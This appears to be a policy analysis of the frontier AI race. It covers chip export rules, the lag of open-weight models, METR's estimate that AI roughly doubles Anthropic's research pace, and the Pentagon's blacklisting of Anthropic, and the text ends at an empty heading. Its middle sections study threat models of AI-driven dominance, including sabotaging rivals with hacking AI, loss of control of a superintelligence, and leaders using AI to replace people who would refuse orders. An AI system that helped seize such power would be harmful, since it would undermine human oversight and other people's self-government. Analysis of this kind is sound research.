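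Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such a company.

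The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would take more than seven months to do the computation that Epoch attributes to Kimi K2.5. Under the limit, a company could still run a small service or modify an existing model. It might also rent chips below the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, though splitting a large training run between them would be difficult.

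The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule loosened controls in one respect by repealing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, though the government had never enforced it.

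The change is too recent to appear in any measured lag. A model that came out in November had finished most of its training before the rule existed, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. If enforcement works, the effect should appear in models released from about mid-2027.

### Why published lags can mislead

Benchmarks may understate how far followers are behind the leaders. Benchmark tasks are usually well defined and easy to mark, and a developer can train a model on similar ones, so a follower's model may match a leader's score without being as useful. Epoch compared six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data tools and short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that no model was reliably good enough. They found that the best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, while open-weight models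 struggled even on well-defined tasks.

AISI's tests have a smaller bias in the opposite direction. AISI did not adjust its setup to get the best performance from each open-weight model, so it thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

A larger problem is that published estimates usually measure the lag from a model's release, which can be long after the company first had the model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. A rival that matched o3 in August 2025 would have been four months behind the release but eight months behind the announcement. Followers delay releases too, but a follower that wants attention and customers has less reason to wait.

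Leading companies now hold back some of their strongest systems altogether:

- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.
- Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, Reuters reported.
- In November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, PYMNTS reports, it found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox.
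- Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to partners on 30 September, though it opened the model to everyone 13 days later.

These cases distort the measurements by different amounts. Argon's restricted period added less than two weeks to any lag measured from its public release. GPT-6.1 Astra never appeared in public comparisons, and nobody outside the company can say how far ahead of its rivals it was.

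OpenAI has since revealed a little about its unreleased work. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's internal scores for how well its models predict text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the chart includes a further improvement for OpenAI's next internal model.

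Pachocki wants all developers to publish this score so that outsiders can compare them. Mowshowitz supports the idea but sees two difficulties. Companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. The measure also leaves out everything a company does to a model after its initial training. On OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable.

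### Signs that the gap is closing or widening

The large jumps of April 2026 provide a good test of whether open-weight models' lag is stable. If it were still within AISI's range of four to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview on cyber tasks between August and November. In the October figures, GLM-5.3 was five points short, with about a month of that period left. An independent finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro or another open-weight model has caught up would suggest that the lag is stable, but if another six months pass without one, the lag will clearly have grown.

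It would also suggest the gap was closing if a developer other than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI led the index, or if open-weight models did as well on long, poorly defined work as on benchmarks. A shorter average lag would be weaker evidence if it came from closed companies releasing fewer of their best models.

A long stay at the top would suggest the gap was widening. If Fable 5.2 were still leading in late February 2027, it would have led for longer than any model since GPT-4. A growing lead in index points would also suggest a widening gap, even if the lag in months stayed the same. Either sign would help show whether a lead compounds.

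The most informative data would be the date each company finished training a model and an outside evaluation of the model from that time. Researchers could then measure the gap between the models companies have, rather than between the ones they sell.

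## Whether a small lead could become lasting control

To gain lasting control, a developer a few months ahead of its rivals would have to use automated research to pull further ahead and turn its better AI into power over them before they caught up. The evidence on automated research improved a great deal in autumn 2026, when Anthropic let outsiders study its internal data, but the evidence on gaining power over rivals is still mostly economic models and historical comparisons.

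### Estimates of the return to research

Fully automated research speeds itself up if the return to research is above one, because each doubling of effort then arrives sooner than the last. Published estimates fall both above and below one. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated a return of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought in 2025, used 1.2 as their central estimate for AI software and considered 0.4 to 3.6 plausible.

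Within that range, the growth of research could speed up or slow down. With a return of 1.2, each doubling of total research takes 13% less time than the one before. With 0.4, each doubling takes about 50% longer, and with 3.6, it takes only a sixth as long.

Past data can't narrow the range much, because AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Better ideas produced that saving, but researchers tested many of them with ever larger experiments. In a laboratory with a million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of them might be waiting to run their experiments. In 2025, two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill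 and Cheryl Wu, used AI companies' data to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. One version of their analysis suggested that they can do so easily, and another that they hardly can at all.

The estimates of returns describe a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is

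a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when existing algorithms are 1% better. It is usually well below one, because the easy ideas are found first. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's capability by c percent, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up discovery by b percent, so the feedback from AI is b × c.

In the simple growth model, a is about 0.17 when the return is 1.2. Full automation makes b × c equal to one, so the total is 1.17 and progress accelerates. If AI contributes only half as much, the total is 0.67 and progress slows unless the developer adds people or chips. A return above one therefore does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

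Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on what engineers report about their own speed. Research productivity would double after eight points at the 9% rate, compared with five at 15%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

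Even a figure above 15% might not last, because human judgement, data or computing power could become the bottleneck once AI had sped up everything else. AI might also get better at tuning models for benchmarks without getting better at most paid work, in which case a developer could move far ahead on the index but gain little power.

### What Anthropic measured

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers such figures so that the public can follow how far AI is building its own successors.

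The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5), as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 4, "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large pieces under close direction, and none was at level 5. These figures are self-reported. Anthropic derived them from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic's own models did the rating.

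The share of the work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help on other tasks could matter more than the tasks it leads.

Anthropic had also said in an August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a speed-up of more than two plausible. An outside evaluator who read the private version calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

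### An outside look at the data

That evaluator was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up research at a frontier company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

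METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Other measures give a wide spread:

| Measure | Speed-up | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Index scores since October 2025, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's data |
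| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 to 3) | METR |
| Staff using the newest internal model | About 12 times for their own work | Self-reported in Slack polls |

The staff's figure is the least reliable. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered them with little thought and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and question framing. But the gap between 12 and 2 may be partly real, because an engineer who writes code twelve times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

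Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) started from the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. He calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output if each line is as good as before, which is doubtful. Some of his colleagues disagree.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR has no confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study. Benchmarks may also exaggerate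 the gain, because they test work that is easy to check. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the faster progress it found after reasoning models appeared in 2024.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. If he is right, Anthropic has methods that its rivals lack, and a lasting lead would depend on keeping them secret.

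The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

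Evidence from OpenAI is more limited. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That month more than 20 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI progress. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. Extrapolations and targets are much weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

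AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, but a single doubling of pace isn't compounding. For the gains to compound, the speed-up would have to keep growing as the models improved, and one year of data is too little to show whether it does. Whether a speed-up widens a lead depends on whether other developers match it. Suppose a leader doubles its speed and a rival four months behind continues at its old pace. A year later, the rival is eight months behind. If the rival makes the same gain four months after the leader, the lag stays at four months, though each month now represents twice as much progress.

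### A decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's (2026) report for RAND, asks when a lead in AI would let one economy permanently outgrow another. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which the lead reinforces itself, and gaps in productivity and income widen until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. He says this is not a claim about coercion. A country a hundred times richer than another could still be unable to give it orders.

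His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z) and in hardware. When chips are plentiful, and leaving aside any initial head start, the gaps in quality and use change as follows:

- change in x = λx × x + β × z
- change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

Negative values of λx and λz mean that the gaps shrink by themselves, as ideas spread and the follower adopts AI. The other terms widen the gaps. The leader learns from wider use how to improve its AI (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). When λx and λz are both negative, the gaps grow if β × ρ is larger than λx × λz.

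In Sytsma's "scaling wall" scenario, both gaps decay at about 25% a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because β times ρ (0.005) is smaller than the product of the two decay rates (0.0625), and the gap halves about every four years. In his "development flywheel" scenario, the gaps decay at about 20% a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Their product is 0.81, far above the decay rates' product of 0.04, so the gap would double about once a year until chips ran short.

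A shortage of chips slows the leader's deployment, but it doesn't necessarily help the follower, because a leader that spends enough of its extra income on new hardware can add chips faster than a poorer rival can.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The leader's and follower's economies converged in about 21% of them. In half of the simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The length of the initial lead hardly affected whether the economies converged, but it affected how far apart they ended up. When capital moved quickly, a three-month lead produced a hundredfold gap in 46% of runs and a two-year lead in 62%.

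These percentages depend on the range of λx that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five-eighths of his runs assumed that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. In the equations above, that assumption guarantees divergence. To get the upper limit of 0.50, he assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the relevant extra speed would survive as a lasting gap after ideas had spread. The dispute is over how much of a lead survives.

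The model is more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on self-reinforcing progress. By a rough calculation from Sytsma's ranges and results, 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% of the others. Sytsma also tested a package of controls on chips and supply chains that began once the leader was five times as rich. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6% of cases with it. Starting the controls earlier generally helped more than making them stronger.

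He assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, and he leaves out alliances. His results also concern whole economies, whereas a company that became so rich would still pay taxes, need electricity and be subject to a government's laws.

### How long it takes to turn a lead into power

Sabotage could be the fastest way to widen a lead. A leader with much better hacking AI might damage a rival's project within days or weeks. If the attack set the rival back six months, a four-month lead would grow to ten months. But victims repair the damage. The Stuxnet virus, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A leader would have to keep attacking, and could expect retaliation.

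Economic dominance takes far longer. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the leader in Sytsma's simulations needed about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. A developer with a lead of a few months would have to stay ahead, and keep its rivals from copying it, for most of that time.

Political influence usually takes years to build as well. An AI company could pay for election campaigns, supply the software that ministries depend on and shape what voters read. Officials who noticed could act against the company long before it succeeded, if they were still willing. A head of government would need less time, because he already commands the police and the army and could use AI to replace people who might refuse his orders.

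A leader could also use one method to gain time for another, for example by repeatedly sabotaging its rivals while its economy grew. Combining methods this way is more dangerous than using any one alone, but it would give other states years of warning.

### Whether rivals would strike first

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give one of them complete dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

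Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has cause to fear a rival's project whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival keeps control of a superintelligence, it could use it to find hidden nuclear submarines or build a missile shield, removing the threat of retaliation. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. A threatened state could quietly disrupt training with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. They argue that no power, knowing this, would try to seize dominance outright. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

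Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. One difficulty is knowing when to act. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and companies keep their best models private. METR had Anthropic's cooperation for eleven weeks and still couldn't tell whether the company was progressing 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

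Deterrence by sabotage is also harder than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power only has to be able to punish an attacker afterwards, while a saboteur has to stop the project in time and may have to do it again a few months later. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent, so whoever is ahead might not believe the threat.

Large data centres are hard to hide, and even a moderate chance of an attack on them might persuade a government to share control or slow down. The threat of attack is much weaker protection against a lead that grows gradually, since no single month's progress would seem worth a war. It also gives a company little protection against another company in the same country.

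### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had the bomb, and it also had about half of the world's manufacturing. It still did not gain lasting control, which suggests that a technological lead does not easily turn into control.

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb until 1949, but it did not turn that lead into lasting control. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and never used the bomb to force the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe.

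Part of the reason is that the United States had few atomic bombs during its monopoly. It had about nine in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and few aircraft that could carry them. It could have destroyed several Soviet cities, but it had sent most of its army home and could hardly have occupied the country. Its lead was almost over by the time it had a large stockpile.

American leaders were also unwilling to start another war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, but the US government did not act on the idea. It also did not know how little time it had left. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

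The American nuclear monopoly is evidence against the view that a lead brings control by itself, but it is less reassuring about AI that does research. An atomic bomb could not design a better bomb, recruit an army or run a factory. A country that made ten years of technical progress during a four-year monopoly might have had many more options than Truman did. The monopoly also lasted about twelve times as long as a four-month lead, but if automated research made progress ten times faster, four months would bring 40 months of ordinary progress, almost as much time as the monopoly lasted. The historical case therefore can't settle whether a small lead could become lasting control unless we also know how much the gains from AI research would compound.

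### What would settle the two questions

The clearest evidence of compounding would be a developer whose progress kept speeding up while its staff and computing power stayed the same. No company is likely to run that experiment, so Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for figures that would help outsiders estimate the result: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how spending is divided between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. An assessment like METR's at OpenAI and Google would also show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead or everyone is speeding up together.

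Anthropic's pace over the next year will help show whether its gains from AI are compounding. If the pace stays at about twice the old rate while the models get much better, the gain is large but isn't compounding. If it rises to three times and then five times the old rate without a matching increase in chips, the feedback has become much stronger. Repeating METR's measurement with the same method would make the comparison far more reliable than another staff poll would.

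The main sign of whether a lead is becoming lasting control is what happens to rivals. Sytsma suggests tracking how quickly AI use grows, how much of the income goes into new hardware and how much developers learn from deployment. If a leader used money its AI had earned to buy a rising share of the world's chips, while its rivals fell further behind every year, that would fit his account of a decisive advantage. If a rival lost access to chips or suffered a serious attack, but a year later was back within a few months of the frontier, that would be strong evidence against it.

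## How much control governments have taken so far

Governments could take over whatever lead a company gained, but by late November 2026 companies still made nearly all the decisions about what to train. Governments had more say over releases than over training, mainly outside the United States, and they owned little of the leading developers. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was the hardest test of a government's power over one of these developers.

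### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

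In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each ban (Amodei, 2026). He thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, although he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would rule out very little surveillance.

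The two bans were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, or change or switch off a model it had already delivered. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such terms at all, and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

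On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the bans. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February, and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

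The government never carried out the threat to use the act, so no court has decided whether it can make a company supply an AI model on terms the company rejects.

### The blacklisting

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Applied literally, this ban could have crippled Anthropic, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, also sell services to the Pentagon.

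The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the great majority of customers were unaffected.

The Pentagon also kept negotiating. On the day the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here". But the Pentagon didn't urgently need an agreement, because it had announced a deal with OpenAI at about the time of the blacklisting. Competition among developers had strengthened the government's position, and the government would lose that advantage if it built a national project around a single company.

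### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designations under both laws on 9 March, in separate courts, and has so far won one case and lost the other. The early rulings in the table come from Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

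| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Effect in November | Government may not enforce it | Applies to Pentagon contracts |

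In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated its right to free speech. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model, so its case depended on the claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that claim hard to reconcile with officials' discussions about how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

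Lin wrote in her ruling that the Pentagon was free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic. She also rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

The majority in Washington thought the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges decided that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

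Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading fits the meaning of sabotage better, since saboteurs hide what they are doing. The majority can answer that the law also covers other kinds of manipulation.

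Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

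### What the dispute gave the government

So far the government has been able to punish Anthropic but not to make it comply. Anthropic kept both bans and lost the Pentagon's business, though ETV Bharat notes that the appeals ruling does not bar its products from the rest of the federal government. The financial threat was still serious, and a smaller company might have given in. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that bringing back the broader measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of the original contract.

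The Washington ruling could also influence how companies train their models. Mondaq notes that the majority saw a risk in Anthropic's training methods even if the company had no access to Claude after delivery. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A developer that wants defence contracts therefore has a financial reason to train models that refuse less, even if no official orders it to.

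### Asking a company to delay a release

OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials had some influence over the date, but a request left the formal decision with OpenAI.

Companies may still find it hard to refuse a request from a large customer that has just blacklisted a competitor. How much a developer loses by agreeing depends on what the others do. If they all waited the 30 days that Trump's June order asked for, none would lose its place, but a developer that waited alone could lose more than half of a typical seven-week lead. A voluntary review is therefore most likely to fail when the race is close, unless officials can make every company take part.

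### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for about 433 million shares, at $20.47 each. The money came from $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Two weeks earlier Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign.

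The stake gave the government a share of Intel's value but very little control over the company. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It did get the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which makes selling the factories less attractive.

Two months before the Intel deal, the government took a "golden share" in US Steel, a special share that lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants without holding a large stake. A golden share in an AI company could let officials block a release or a merger without paying for a large stake. The government has no known holding of either kind in an American frontier developer. Intel makes chips but doesn't train frontier models, so the deal shows only that the government is willing to become a shareholder in a company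 it considers strategically important.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The AFP report *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026) calls the accord a commitment to self-police and says Trump described it as "morally binding".

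The accord has no legal force, so the companies still decide what to train and release. It may have some indirect effect. American consumer-protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that falsely claimed to have allowed an audit. An auditor's findings would also give officials better information than they have now. But the accord does not let the government stop a model that an auditor considers dangerous.

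### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

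The name suggests a much larger effort than the announcement described. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI, and on 29 September he ordered agencies to use the term wherever the law allowed, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The force coordinates agencies and talks to companies, infrastructure operators, religious organisations and others. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not operate as a research laboratory, so it is not the government AGI project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

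The force's first task is a report, due in 120 days (about the start of February 2027), on the risks and opportunities of AI and what role the federal government should play in overseeing it. The force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and system failures, and recommend how the government could respond, including with powers it already has. It has not visibly used any power over a company since the announcement. The February report could still matter a lot if it recommends compulsory reviews or a new use of the Defense Production Act.

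Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump has also resisted tighter regulation and argued that a slowdown could help Chinese companies. These statements are much better evidence against a pause than against a government takeover of AI companies. If officials came to believe that private companies were losing to China or failing to protect their models, the same wish to be first could lead them to take control.

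### China's direction of its companies

The Chinese government has more control over releases than the American government, which has had to ask companies to delay them. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public, and the models must follow the state's rules on political content. This gives Chinese officials a routine way to delay a product.

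A government can also gain influence through a very small stake. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which came with one of three board seats. ByteDance develops AI models and runs Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The US government's much larger stake in Intel, 9.9%, came with no board seat.

Officials have tried to influence training too. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. After persistent technical trouble, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and officials did not force it to keep using Huawei's. It still used Huawei's chips to run the model.

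China still has several rival developers. Its government would face far fewer legal obstacles to merging them into one project than Washington would. It apparently hasn't done so, perhaps because officials think competition produces better models, or because they don't yet consider AGI close enough to justify a merger.

### The European Union's power to restrict models

The European Union has none of the most advanced AI developers, but it has clear legal power over those that sell there. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

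Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

These powers are stronger than anything in the White House accord, but they apply only in the European market. The Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but its American developer could still use it for research or sell it elsewhere. The powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how readily the Commission will use them against a company whose products European businesses depend on.

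### Public investment in India and the Gulf

India's government has mostly tried to help companies build models. In 2024 it approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which gives developers cheap access to a shared pool of chips. In 2025 it chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build a large model for Indian languages. Because Sarvam needed those chips, the government had some influence over what the company trained. The mission's five-year budget is less than 0.2% of what four American technology companies planned to spend on data centres and other investment in 2026 alone. It can support domestic alternatives, but it is hardly enough for an Indian AGI project.

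The Gulf states have far more to invest, and they own AI developers outright. A research institute funded by Abu Dhabi's government publishes the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company called Humain. Neither has trained a world-leading model.

Gulf states have bought minority stakes in three American frontier developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, bought into OpenAI and xAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a funding round at Anthropic in September 2025. The US government has had no known stake in any of the three. The Gulf states' holdings give them a share of any profits but don't let them decide what the companies train or release.

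### Anthropic's stock market listing

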